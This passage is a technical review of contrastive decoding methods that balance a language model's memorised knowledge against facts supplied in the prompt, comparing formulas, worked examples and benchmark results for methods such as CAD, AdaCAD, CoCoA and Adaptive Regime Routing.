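*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes the later method closest to ATBias. In its simplest form, the method adds a fixed bonus to every token that occurs in the supplied text. It does not need to extract names, but it also rewards words like "of" and "is", and it does not penalise the memorised answer. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts what the model has memorised, this simple version scored between 26 and 36 percent with three models, while CAD scored between 45 and 58 percent. A bonus without a penalty also did poorly on conflicts in the ATBias ablation. When the passage agreed with what the model had memorised, the simple version beat CAD on all three models.

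Some of the baselines in that comparison look doubtful, however. COIECD, a variant of CAD, scored between 1.5 and 6.3 percent on NQ-Swap, but in the tests in *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) it did about as well as CAD on the same kind of question.

According to Jiang and colleagues, COIECD classifies tokens but still adjusts all of them. It uses an information measure to separate tokens that signal a conflict from those that don't. It starts from the context pass's probabilities for conflict tokens and the memory pass's for the others, then adds the contrast to both groups.

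*Parameters vs. Context* (2025), by some of the ATBias researchers, presents CK-PLUG, a method that leaves the scores unchanged at most steps. It compares the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, in the two passes and adjusts the scores only where the context has made the model less certain. It would do so for the failed edit about France, because including the edit in the prompt raises the entropy from 0.01 to 0.95 bits, counting only "French" and "English".

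The same paper has the clearest evidence that restricting an adjustment helps, because one of its tests varied only the restriction. The test used false passages and measured how often a reply contained either the memorised answer or the passage's answer. Replies that contained neither had usually gone wrong. At the setting that favours the context most, Llama-2-7B-chat gave one of the two answers 74.8 percent of the time when CK-PLUG adjusted only the selected steps, close to the 78.9 percent without any adjustment. When CK-PLUG adjusted every step, the figure fell to 30.7 percent. The other three models fell from 82–90 percent to 50–62 percent. This setting ranks tokens purely by how much the context raised their scores, so adjusting every step probably does more damage here than it would with CAD. CK-PLUG needs the memory pass at every step to decide where to intervene, so it lacks the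 speed advantage of ATBias.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also uses a gate. Where the context seems to add nothing, it copies the memory pass's logits exactly, so small differences between the passes cannot change a word. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the method was safe but achieved little. Averaged over six models, it added 0.3 points on passages that contradicted memory, compared with 7.8 for CAD.

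A signal inside the network might identify the right steps to adjust with less computation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures activity in a group of feed-forward layers and finds it high when the model writes names, numbers and answers, but near zero for function words. The paper uses the signal to detect likely errors rather than to apply edits. Combining the signal with ATBias could in principle withhold the bonus from the preposition "in" while allowing it for part of "Dawkins".

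*Accept or Repair* chooses between whole answers instead of tokens. It first generates an ordinary answer and keeps it if the same words occur in the passage. Otherwise it tries up to two contrastive methods, starting with CAD, and prefers an answer that occurs in the passage. On one question, CAD changed a model's correct answer of 111 to "two", whereas this method kept 111. Across six models, Lee and colleagues report gains over ordinary sampling of 12.5 points on contradicting passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, where CAD lost accuracy. The method processed 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, prompts included, while CAD processed only 1.18 times as many because its second prompt omits the passage.

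The check works when the answer can be copied from a passage, but two-hop edits often have no such answer. For example, "Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*" does not contain "United Kingdom", so the correct nationality would fail the check just as "United States" would. A system would have to apply the check to the author's name before the reply gets to the second fact.

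## How strong should the adjustment be, and can it vary from token to token?

A strength that corrects one stubborn fact may be too weak for another, and it may be needlessly strong for most other words in the reply. Jiang and colleagues put most contrastive methods into one formula with a single strength, τ, which makes their settings easier to compare:

q(y) ∝ p_mem(y)^(1−τ) × p_ctx(y)^τ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the products by their sum over the whole vocabulary gives the final probabilities, q(y). The same rule in logits is a softmax over

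(1 − τ) × z_mem(y) + τ × z_ctx(y)

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it decodes as usual with the context in the prompt. Values in between mix the two passes, which Jiang and colleagues call interpolation. Above 1, the exponent on the memory pass is negative, which moves the result beyond the context pass and further from memory, and they call this extrapolation.

Interpolating between the memory pass and the context pass can favour a token that neither ranks first. Suppose the memory pass gives "Stephen" 80 percent, "the" 19 percent and "Richard" 1 percent, while the context pass gives "Stephen" 1 percent, "the" 19 percent and "Richard" 80 percent. At τ = 0.5, "the" becomes the most likely token with 52 percent, although both passes give it only 19 percent. Jiang and colleagues write that interpolated values always lie between those of the two passes, which is true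 of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities but not of each token's probability.

### The two theorems

Both theorems use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The first covers interpolation. With some τ between 0 and 1, the formula gives the distribution closest to the memory pass among all those that differ from the context pass by at most a fixed amount. A looser limit means a smaller τ.

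The second covers extrapolation. It favours distributions that stay close to the context pass but rewards distance from the memory pass. If each unit of that distance adds η units of reward, with η below 1, the formula again gives the best distribution, with τ = 1/(1 − η). For example, η = 0.2 gives τ = 1.25.

The theorems show that the formula is a natural way to trade off one pass against the other. They cannot help choose τ, because they concern only distances between distributions, not whether an answer is true.

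### Converting α and γ

CAD's weights for the context and memory passes are 1 + α and −α, so its τ is 1 + α. DeCK's are 1 and −γ. Multiplying DeCK's scores by 1 + α doesn't change the order of the tokens, and it produces CAD's scores exactly when

γ = α / (1 + α), or equivalently τ = 1 / (1 − γ).

DeCK's γ is therefore the same quantity as the reward η in the second theorem.

| Setting | α | γ | τ |
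|---|---|---|---|
| DeCK, main experiments | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| CAD, news summaries | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| CAD, knowledge conflicts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The γ of 0.5 that made DeCK worse than plain prompting is thus as strong as CAD's usual setting for conflicts. The outcomes probably differ partly because DeCK's replies were chains of reasoning, which gave the adjustment many more words to disturb than CAD's short answers did.

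The conversion guarantees the same choice only under greedy decoding. The gaps between scores are smaller in DeCK than in CAD by a factor of 1 + α, so sampling would be more varied with DeCK. The conversion also covers only DeCK's subtraction, not its boost for words in the edit or its plausibility filter, and either of these can change which token is chosen.

### The strength at which the answer changes

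Let L_mem be the new answer's logit minus the old answer's in the memory pass, and L_ctx the same difference in the context pass. At strength τ, the new answer's lead is

L(τ) = (1 − τ) × L_mem + τ × L_ctx

Setting this to zero gives the strength at which the preference reverses:

τ* = L_mem / (L_mem − L_ctx)

For the failed edit about France, τ* = −7.055 / (−7.055 + 0.516), or about 1.08. The table gives τ* for all four edits for which Bi and colleagues published logits.

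| New answer | Lead in the memory pass | Lead in the context pass | τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | −11.055 | +6.289 | 0.64 |
| Italian | −9.758 | +0.304 | 0.97 |
| English | −7.055 | −0.516 | 1.08 |
| Australia | −13.657 | −4.636 | 1.51 |

The new answer outscores the memorised one at any strength above its threshold. "Bulgaria" and "Italian" already do so under ordinary decoding, but a τ of 0.9 would bring back the memorised answer in place of "Italian". "English" and "Australia" need extrapolation. If an edit statement had widened the old answer's lead, no τ above 0 would put the new answer ahead.

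Jiang and colleagues define a correction case as one in which the memory pass scores the wrong token higher and the context pass scores the right one higher. The threshold must then lie between 0 and 1, and ordinary decoding already gives the right answer. "Bulgaria" and "Italian" fit this definition, but "English" and "Australia" do not, because their context passes still score the old answer higher. The definition therefore excludes stubborn knowledge, the only kind of correction that requires extrapolation.

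The paper's argument that extrapolation helps little when the context is right holds for the cases in the definition, but it does not cover facts that survive a correction. The paper is also inconsistent, since it later states that correction cases need extrapolation. Its method, Adaptive Regime Routing, can move τ to either side of 1. Its benchmark, TriState-Bench, sorts questions by whether the passage is true, so it may well include some facts that survive a correction.

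### AdaCAD: strength from the distance between the passes

The thresholds differ from one edit to the next, and nobody knows them in advance. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking how many times France has hosted the Summer Olympics. A model trained before the 2024 Games has memorised the answer as two. It needs no adjustment if the supplied document is also older than the Games, but it may need one if the document is newer and gives the answer as three.

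AdaCAD keeps CAD's formula but recalculates α at every token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two passes:

α_t = H(m) − ½ × [H(p_mem) + H(p_ctx)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and m is the average of the two distributions. With entropy in bits, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. AdaCAD's τ therefore ranges from 1 to 2.

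The edit about France shows how this works at one position, counting only the two competing answers. "English" has a probability of 0.09 percent in the memory pass and 37.4 percent in the context pass, which average to 18.7 percent. The entropies are 0.010 bits for memory, 0.954 for context and 0.696 for the average, so

α_t = 0.696 − ½ × (0.010 + 0.954) = 0.214

"English" needs an α of only 0.079, so AdaCAD would correct this edit. The result for "Australia" is very different.

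| Counting only the two answers | "English" against "French" | "Australia" against "Europe" |
|---|---|---|
| New answer's probability, memory pass | 0.09% | 0.0001% |
| New answer's probability, context pass | 37.4% | 0.96% |
| AdaCAD's α | 0.214 | 0.005 |
| α needed | 0.079 | 0.514 |
| New answer's final lead | +0.88 | −4.59 |

The edit about London raised the probability of "Australia" several thousandfold, but "Europe" still had about 99 percent in both passes. The two distributions are almost identical, so AdaCAD hardly adjusts the scores. Other tokens would change the exact divergence, but the problem is general because the divergence depends on how much probability the context has already moved. It can therefore be smallest for the memorised facts that are hardest to override.

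Wang and colleagues tested AdaCAD on six question sets with four base models (those without instruction training), using greedy decoding and no worked examples. AdaCAD beat CAD at α = 1 by an average of 14.2 points and ordinary decoding by 2.4. Its gain over ordinary decoding was about 13 points on NQ-Swap, where the passages contradict the real answers, but averaged only about 0.2 on the other five sets.

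CAD at α = 1 is also a weak baseline on ordinary questions, so Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for each of those five sets, using Llama 3 8B. Across the sets, tuned CAD averaged 59.2 percent and AdaCAD 62.6 percent, but ordinary decoding, which is CAD with α = 0, averaged 62.9 percent. The tuned values were 0.25 and 0.5, so the search apparently did not include zero.

To test whether the divergence tracks conflict, Wang and colleagues made a conflict-free set, NQ-Synth, by replacing the answer in each passage with the one Llama 3 70B gave from memory. The highest α AdaCAD used in each reply averaged 0.28 on this set and 0.45 on NQ-Swap. The divergence therefore responds to conflict, but AdaCAD still makes some adjustment when the passage and the model's memory agree.

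AdaCAD adjusts too little at the start of a summary, where the model tends to predict the same generic words with or without the supplied text. Wang and colleagues therefore set a minimum α of 0.3 for longer texts. With instruction-tuned models, the average effect on questions was smaller and less consistent, ranging from a loss of 1.0 point for Mistral to a gain of 2.9 for Llama 2 13B.

### COIECD: two strengths in the same step

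COIECD predates AdaCAD and can give two tokens different strengths at the same step. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) reason in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* that a passage consistent with the model's memory should look like text the model could have written, so tokens that are unusually surprising or unusually predictable may signal a conflict.

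For each token, the test subtracts the entropy of the memory pass from the token's surprisal in the context pass, −log p_ctx(y). A softmax turns the results into a distribution, and tokens above an upper bound or below a lower bound count as conflicting. With the published α of 1, conflicting tokens get τ = 2 and all others get τ = 1.

As printed, however, the test depends only on the context pass and doesn't compare it with memory. The memory pass has one entropy per step, so the formula subtracts the same number from every token, which doesn't change the softmax output. With the published bounds, the leading tokens count as conflicting if at least one other token is more than a quarter as probable as the top token. The upper bound affects only the least probable tokens in the vocabulary, which have almost no chance of being chosen anyway.

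In effect, COIECD checks whether the leading tokens in the context pass have similar probabilities. This works for "English", which is 0.60 times as probable as "French". Both tokens get τ = 2, and "English" ends up 6.0 logits ahead. "Australia" is only about a hundredth as probable as "Europe", so COIECD leaves its score unchanged. COIECD thus tends to fail on the same kind of strongly memorised fact as AdaCAD.

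Yuan and colleagues tested COIECD on original question sets, in which only some passages contradict the model. COIECD beat CAD most clearly with the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 on Natural Questions, where ordinary decoding scored 46.0 percent, CAD 38.9 and COIECD 48.8. With Llama 2 13B, the three scores were much closer, at 46.5, 46.8 and 47.4 percent.

### CoCoA: several signals and an unclear formula

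Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, argue that the Jensen–Shannon divergence misses subtle conflicts. CoCoA combines three signals:

- D, the Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between the passes, which they set to give more weight to improbable tokens.
- ΔH, the entropy of the memory pass minus that of the context pass, which is positive if the context has made the model more certain.
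- m, the gap in probability between the context pass's two leading tokens.

The new divergence would not solve the problem with "Australia". Counting only the two answers, it comes to 0.009, against 0.42 for "English".

The printed formula for combining the signals is also puzzling. With the published settings, and without a negligible constant, it simplifies to

τ = m⁵ / [m⁵ + exp(D + ΔH)]

Khandelwal and colleagues write that a severe conflict should push τ towards 1. But in the formula, a larger D makes τ smaller, so more conflict means more reliance on memory. For "English", τ would be about 0.001, which is practically the memory pass alone. τ also never exceeds 1, so the formula could not correct any stubborn fact.

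The published results do not look like interpolation, though. The table gives Llama 3 70B's accuracy on NQ-Swap and NQ-Synth.

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 |

CoCoA matched CAD on questions where the supplied facts conflicted with memorised ones, and lost only 1.6 points on the others. Khandelwal and colleagues report that, with the same model, CoCoA averaged 77.9 percent over six full question sets, compared with 68.7 for AdaCAD and 66.5 for ordinary decoding.

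Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA's public code contains a second contrast term, which the paper leaves out. The code also fixes the adaptive weight at 0.5 by default. Together these give a constant τ of 1.5, the same as CAD with α = 0.5. One of CoCoA's ablations supports this. With the weight fixed at 0.5, Llama 3 8B scored 62.5 percent on NQ-Swap, compared with 47.8 percent for ordinary decoding. Giving memory half the weight should have lowered the score relative to ordinary decoding, whereas a τ of 1.5 could easily have raised it.

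It is still unclear what produced CoCoA's main results. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, its scores were identical to CAD's at α = 0.5 for Llama 2 13B but far lower for Mistral and Qwen, so a constant τ of 1.5 may not fully explain them. They also found that CoCoA lowered Llama 3 8B's score on Natural Questions from 31.6 to 22.2 percent, while Khandelwal and colleagues report a rise from 44.6 to 49.3. Until someone reconciles the paper with the code, CoCoA's results are weak evidence for its three signals.

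### Attention maps and a trained classifier

The methods so far infer a conflict from the output probabilities. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, look inside the network instead. For each attention head, they compare the average attention to the output so far with the average attention to the supplied context:

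S = output attention / (context attention + output attention)

A small classifier, which they train on labelled examples, takes the scores from all the heads and predicts whether the input contains a conflict. If it predicts none, the model uses ordinary decoding, with τ = 1. Otherwise the method applies CAD's formula with

α_adj = α / (1 + λ × ŝ)

where ŝ is the average of the scores. Zhou and colleagues set α and λ to 1, so α_adj lies between 0.5 and 1 and τ between 1.5 and 2.

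They call S "contextual fidelity" and want a weaker adjustment when the model already relies on the context. But S as printed rises with attention to the output, so the adjustment would be strongest when the model attends most to the context. The classifier can learn from the scores in either direction, but the formula for α_adj is fixed and works as intended only if S rises with attention to the context.

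GPT-4o judged the answers on six question sets. Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 56.9 percent with ordinary decoding to 71.4 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for AdaCAD. The other three models gained between 6.9 and 11.0 points over ordinary decoding.

An ablation with Llama 2 7B separates the effects of the method's parts on ConflictKG, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues built with both conflicting and consistent passages.

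| Method | Accuracy on ConflictKG |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.0 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 77.5 |
| Variable strength on every input | 78.6 |
| Variable strength with the classifier | 81.1 |
| The same, with a classifier trained on NQ-Swap | 76.9 |

Most of the gain came from the contrast. Varying its strength added 1.1 points to CAD's score, and the classifier added another 2.5. The full method scored slightly below CAD when its training data came from a different question set, although Zhou and colleagues write that it still beat the existing methods. A developer would therefore need labelled conflicts that resemble the questions users will ask.

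### Evidence in the size of the logits

*ECD* (Sui, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes evidence-guided contrastive decoding. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 82, 80 and 77, but *ECD* treats the larger logits as a sign of more evidence from training.

Their method takes the 25 highest logits in each pass and sets negative ones to zero. It uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. From this it calculates an overall uncertainty U for each pass, which is higher when the candidates are evenly matched or when the logits are small. The strength is

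τ = U_mem / (U_mem + U_ctx)

If both passes are equally uncertain, τ is 0.5. It approaches 1 only if the memory pass is far more uncertain than the context pass, and it never exceeds 1. The method therefore cannot correct "English" or "Australia". Its main purpose is to protect the model from irrelevant documents.

The absolute size of logits probably does not carry this information. Their overall level affects U but not the model's predictions, so ordinary training does little to keep that level meaningful. The strength may also vary very little. If all 25 logits were 10 in the memory pass and 15 in the context pass, τ would be only 0.59.

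Even so, Sui and colleagues report that the method beat every fixed τ they tried between 0 and 1. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and the top passage from a search, it averaged 51.9 percent on four question sets, compared with 47.3 for ordinary decoding and 49.6 for the best rival method. The paper's "4.7%" improvement over that rival is a relative figure, equal to 2.3 points. When they instead supplied the tenth-ranked passage, as an example of irrelevant text, the method scored 62.3 percent on TriviaQA, compared with 37.6 for ordinary decoding. The model scored 61.6 percent with no passage, so most of this gain probably came from ignoring the passage.

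On NQ-Swap, the method did about as well as ordinary decoding, and CAD did better than both. This is expected from the formula, since a τ below 1 can only move the output back towards memory.

None of these strengths can resolve a conflict between two documents in the same prompt, because the context pass processes both together and τ controls only the balance between that pass and memory. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for questions with several retrieved documents, some of which may be outdated or irrelevant.

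## What happens when the supplied fact is wrong?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when its prompt contains a falsehood. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues argue that a model should base its answer on the supplied passage even when it conflicts with what the model has memorised, because the passage may contain newer or private information. An operator who supplies a fact usually wants the model to use it. If the model gives its memorised answer instead, that is a fault, even when the answer is true.

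Jiang and colleagues start with systems that search for documents. A search can return a mistaken or irrelevant page, and *Parameters vs. Context* adds that someone may have planted the page. Neither the page nor the model's memory deserves automatic trust, so the decoder should weigh one against the other.

FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, counts the option supported by the passage as correct, even though that option is false. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee and colleagues report that CAD raised the average score of six models from 63.6 to 73.7 percent. The models therefore chose the false option about 10 percentage points more often with CAD, which is a concern if someone might plant false text in the passage.

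The method in *Accept or Repair* scored 80.4 percent, helped by a step the paper calls a memory veto. If the passage doesn't support the model's first answer, the method runs the same question without the passage to get the model's memorised answer. It then blocks that answer if the passage favours a different option. On FaithEval, the blocked answer will often be the true one.

The right policy depends on where the text comes from. "Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*" is false, but a model that has received it as an edit should still name Dawkins as the author. *Two Views, Two Strengths* acknowledges the limits of following supplied text in its ethics statement, and recommends that passages retrieved from sources a system doesn't control be checked before decoding.

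### Testing what each model knows first

Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to measure how decoding methods handle both true and false passages. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact has three versions of a question and two passages. One passage gives the right answer, and the other replaces it with a different name of the same type. For example, in one false passage, John Adams is the first president of the United States.

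Jiang and colleagues then asked each model the three questions without a passage, using greedy decoding and several random samples. They counted a fact as known if the model got all three questions right under greedy decoding and in most of the samples, and as wrongly memorised if it failed all three by the same standard. They discarded the rest as uncertain. The four base models had the wrong answer for 11 to 20 percent of the facts.

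The benchmark combines these results with the passages to make 400 cases of each type for each model:

- Correction cases pair a wrongly memorised fact with the true passage.
- Resistance cases pair a known fact with the false passage.
- Agreement cases pair a known fact with the true passage.

Cases in which both sources are wrong are left out, because no balance between them would give the right answer.

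Testing each model first ensures that every resistance case pairs a correct memory with a false passage. However, the prompt tells the model to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that answers George Washington after reading about Adams gets credit for ignoring the instruction. Some of the low resistance scores may therefore reflect instruction-following, although base models follow instructions only loosely.

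### No fixed strength handles both

The table gives exact-match percentages for correction cases, then resistance cases, as the strength τ rises from memory alone to CAD's usual setting.

| τ | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory alone) | 2.0 / 91.5 | 0.0 / 71.8 | 0.0 / 74.3 | 0.0 / 94.3 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 / 71.0 | 2.3 / 45.0 | 6.0 / 36.5 | 11.8 / 62.8 |
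| 0.5 | 40.8 / 42.5 | 20.5 / 28.5 | 31.3 / 12.5 | 38.5 / 29.3 |
| 0.75 | 70.5 / 17.8 | 66.0 / 15.8 | 73.0 / 3.5 | 71.5 / 11.3 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 59.5 / 4.5 | 91.3 / 5.3 | 89.5 / 1.0 | 86.5 / 1.8 |
| 1.25 | 44.5 / 1.5 | 90.8 / 1.8 | 77.5 / 0.5 | 85.3 / 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 33.0 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 0.8 | 58.5 / 0.3 | 80.3 / 1.5 |
| 2 (CAD) | 21.8 / 0.8 | 70.5 / 0.3 | 25.8 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 0.5 |

Memory alone scores below 100 percent on resistance cases partly because the first test accepts any answer containing the right name, while the final score requires an exact match.

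Under ordinary decoding, these models already follow a false passage almost every time, so CAD can make them only slightly worse at resisting one. CAD does more harm on correction cases, where the passage is true, lowering scores by 21 to 64 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute such losses to answers that run on too long or stop too early.

Reducing τ from 1 to 0.75 improves both correction and resistance in Llama 3, but the other three models lose more on correction than they gain on resistance. Mistral, for example, loses 25.3 points on correction and gains 10.5 on resistance, so the change would produce a net gain only if more than about 71 percent of its conflicts involved a false passage. The threshold is 61 percent for Llama 2 and 87 percent for Qwen. An operator whose documents were wrong that often would do better to replace them.

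### Adaptive Regime Routing

Jiang and colleagues propose Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which chooses a direction as well as a strength for every token. A gate compares the probability of the top token in the context pass with that of the top token in the memory pass. If the context pass is more confident, ARR moves away from memory, and otherwise it moves towards memory:

τ = 1 + s if the context pass is more confident

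τ = 1 − s otherwise

The strength s is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions of the two passes, scaled between 0 and 1. AdaCAD uses the same measure but can only add it.

| Model | Correction: ordinary → ARR | Resistance: ordinary → ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 |
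| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 |

This is a much better tradeoff than lowering τ everywhere. For the three models that lose accuracy on correction, ARR gives a net gain in accuracy once between 13 and 20 percent of conflicts involve a false passage. False passages could be that common with open web search, but should not be with a well-kept store of edits.

The losses are sometimes large. On Natural Questions, where the passages contain the right answer, ARR cut Qwen's score from 60.4 to 48.4 percent. Mistral and Llama 2 lost two or three points, while Llama 3 gained almost five. Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 13B fell from 77.0 to 59.2 percent on correction cases and rose only from 0.5 to 11.0 percent on resistance cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this result as a limitation.

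They also conclude that the gate matters more than the formula that sets the strength. With Qwen, the gate with a constant strength (s) of 0.5 averaged 59.9 percent over the three kinds of case, compared with 54.8 for AdaCAD. But ordinary decoding scored 58.8 percent and the full method 63.3, so the gate with a constant strength achieved only about a quarter of the full method's improvement over ordinary decoding.

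### Confidence is not truth

ARR assumes that the more confident pass is more likely to be right. A false passage can break this assumption because a model may be very confident when it only has to copy a name. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and is choosing only between "Paris" and "Lyon". From memory it gives "Paris" 90 percent, but a false passage raises "Lyon" to 95 percent. The gate then sets τ to 1.62, which favours the passage and strengthens the error. If the model had given "Paris" 96 percent from memory, τ would have been 0.26 and "Paris" would have remained the more likely answer.

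ARR's resistance scores are only 18 to 36 percent of what the same models score with no passage, which suggests that false passages often mislead the models. Better-written false passages could do more damage, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that models followed a false claim more often when a coherent passage supported it.

*Parameters vs. Context* offers some support for using the model's confidence as a signal of whether a supplied passage is true. On Natural Questions, false passages tended to raise the model's uncertainty at the answer, while true passages clearly lowered it. False passages had a weaker effect in two of the comparisons, though, so this signal can still miss the most convincing falsehoods.

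The gate can also reject a statement the operator wants the model to accept. The next table shows ARR applied to the four edits for which Bi and colleagues published logits, counting only the old and new answers.

| New answer | Top probability, memory pass | Top probability, context pass | ARR's τ | τ needed for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 99.998% | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Italian | 99.99% | 57.5% | 0.63 | 0.97 |
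| English | 99.9% | 62.6% | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Australia | 99.9999% | 99.0% | 0.995 | 1.51 |

ARR would give the memorised answer in all four cases, including the two edits that succeed under ordinary decoding. In the "Bulgaria" case, the passes disagree almost completely, so s is close to 1, and a difference of 0.2 points in confidence is enough to switch τ between 0.01 and 1.99. Other tokens in the vocabulary could change these results, but the two sets of scores would still contain no information about who wrote the prompt. This matters because all four statements are false, and someone guarding against planted text would want the model to reject them, while someone maintaining a store of edits would want it to accept them. Jiang and colleagues concede that their gate does not model the reliability of the source.

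### Irrelevant documents

A document that lacks the answer is a different problem from one that states a false answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, address irrelevant documents with a method known as ACD. Its strength depends on the entropy H of each pass:

τ = H_mem / (H_mem + H_ctx)

If the model is less certain with the passage than without it, τ falls below 0.5 and ACD gives more weight to the model's memory than to the passage. Because τ never exceeds 1, ACD cannot correct strongly memorised errors.

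Kim and colleagues gave each model the top passage from a Wikipedia search and split the questions by whether that passage contained the answer. These are the exact-match percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| Question set | Answer in the passage? | Ordinary decoding | CAD | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | yes | 86.9 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| TriviaQA | no | 36.0 | 27.3 | 43.8 |
| Natural Questions | yes | 63.1 | 58.4 | 62.0 |
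| Natural Questions | no | 14.4 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| PopQA | yes | 83.0 | 76.8 | 84.5 |
| PopQA | no | 8.6 | 6.4 | 13.6 |

ACD improved every score when the passage was irrelevant and lost about a point in one of the other three comparisons. CAD scored lower than ordinary decoding in every comparison. On TriviaQA as a whole, Llama 3 scored 61.7 percent with no passage and 61.3 percent with one, so retrieving a passage didn't help under ordinary decoding. ACD raised the score to 66.3 percent.

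Kim and colleagues also measured how well τ separates useful passages from irrelevant ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, τ at the first token scored between 73 and 80. But the irrelevant passages were paired with questions the model could answer from memory, and the useful ones with questions it could not. τ could therefore separate the two groups by reflecting the model's certainty about its memorised answer, even if it carried no information about the passage.

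ACD helps when the supplied text is irrelevant, but not when it is false. On NQ-Swap, whose passages contain a deliberately wrong name, ACD gave the passage's answer about as often as ordinary decoding did. Kim and colleagues consider this a strength because they wanted ACD to follow relevant passages that contradict the model's memory.

### Letting the model abstain

Sometimes neither the model's memory nor the supplied context contains the answer. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), by much the same group, adds a third pass that prompts the model to decline if it doesn't know. The method, Contrastive Decoding with Abstention (CDA), weights the memory and context passes by how much information each seems to provide, and gives the remaining weight to the abstention pass.

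CDA estimates that information by comparing each pass's entropy with the entropy after a prompt that has placeholders instead of a question and passage. The printed formula seems to have its sign reversed. It gives a source weight only if the real prompt makes the model less certain than the placeholders did, but according to the description, a source should get more weight when the prompt is informative.

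The evaluation of CDA used equal numbers of questions with and without a memorised answer, each paired once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one. In a quarter of these cases the model had neither a memorised answer nor a relevant passage, so it could answer at most three quarters from the available information. The table, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage, shows how Llama 3 8B Instruct responded on Natural Questions.

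| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 50.0% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| The same prompt with CAD | 48.3% | 51.4% | 0.3% |
| ACD | 62.4% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Prompt with an instruction to abstain | 38.4% | 42.7% | 18.9% |
| CDA | 52.3% | 32.5% | 15.2% |

CDA produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than either kind of prompt. Compared with ACD, its rate of wrong answers was 5 points lower, but its rate of correct answers was also 10 points lower. That trade-off could be worthwhile for medical questions, where a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer, but probably not for a quiz.

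These results don't show that CDA would abstain when a passage is false, because Kim and colleagues assume that every passage is factual and test only whether it is relevant. A false passage that directly answers the question could produce a confident prediction in the context pass, leaving little weight for abstention. The newer method in *Two Views, Two Strengths* subtracts separate passes for the instruction and the passage. On FaithEval passages that lacked the answer, Lee and colleagues found that it also raised the share of "unknown" replies, from 44.1 to 50.0 percent. The prompt had asked for that reply, so the gain again came from following instructions more closely.

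### A dial between memory and context

CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* that adjusts only the steps where the context makes the model less certain, lets the operator choose which source to favour. Its setting α runs from 0 for the context to 1 for memory, and it scores each token y as

α × log p_mem(y) + (1 − α) × log [p_ctx(y) / p_mem(y)]

This α works in the opposite direction from CAD's. Dividing the score by α gives the general formula with τ = (1 − α)/α, so both rank tokens in the same order. An α of 0.5 therefore matches ordinary decoding, an α of 1 uses memory alone, and τ grows without limit as α approaches 0. CK-PLUG considers only the top-ranked tokens from the two passes.

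With false passages on Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B had a memorisation ratio of 43.5 percent under ordinary decoding. Moving the decoding setting fully towards context lowered the ratio to 9.9 percent, and moving it fully towards memory raised it to 71.9 percent. On MQuAKE's edits, the same model's ratio ranged from 26.9 to 76.5 percent, so a single setting that protects against false documents would also make the model reject many edits.

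With CK-PLUG set to rely most on memory, 22.5 percent of replies on Natural Questions still contained the false answer, down from 43.9 percent under ordinary decoding. The share containing the memorised answer rose from 34.1 to 57.6 percent. CK-PLUG does not adjust steps where the passage makes the model more certain, so it is least effective against the most convincing false passages, which probably account for many of the remaining false answers.

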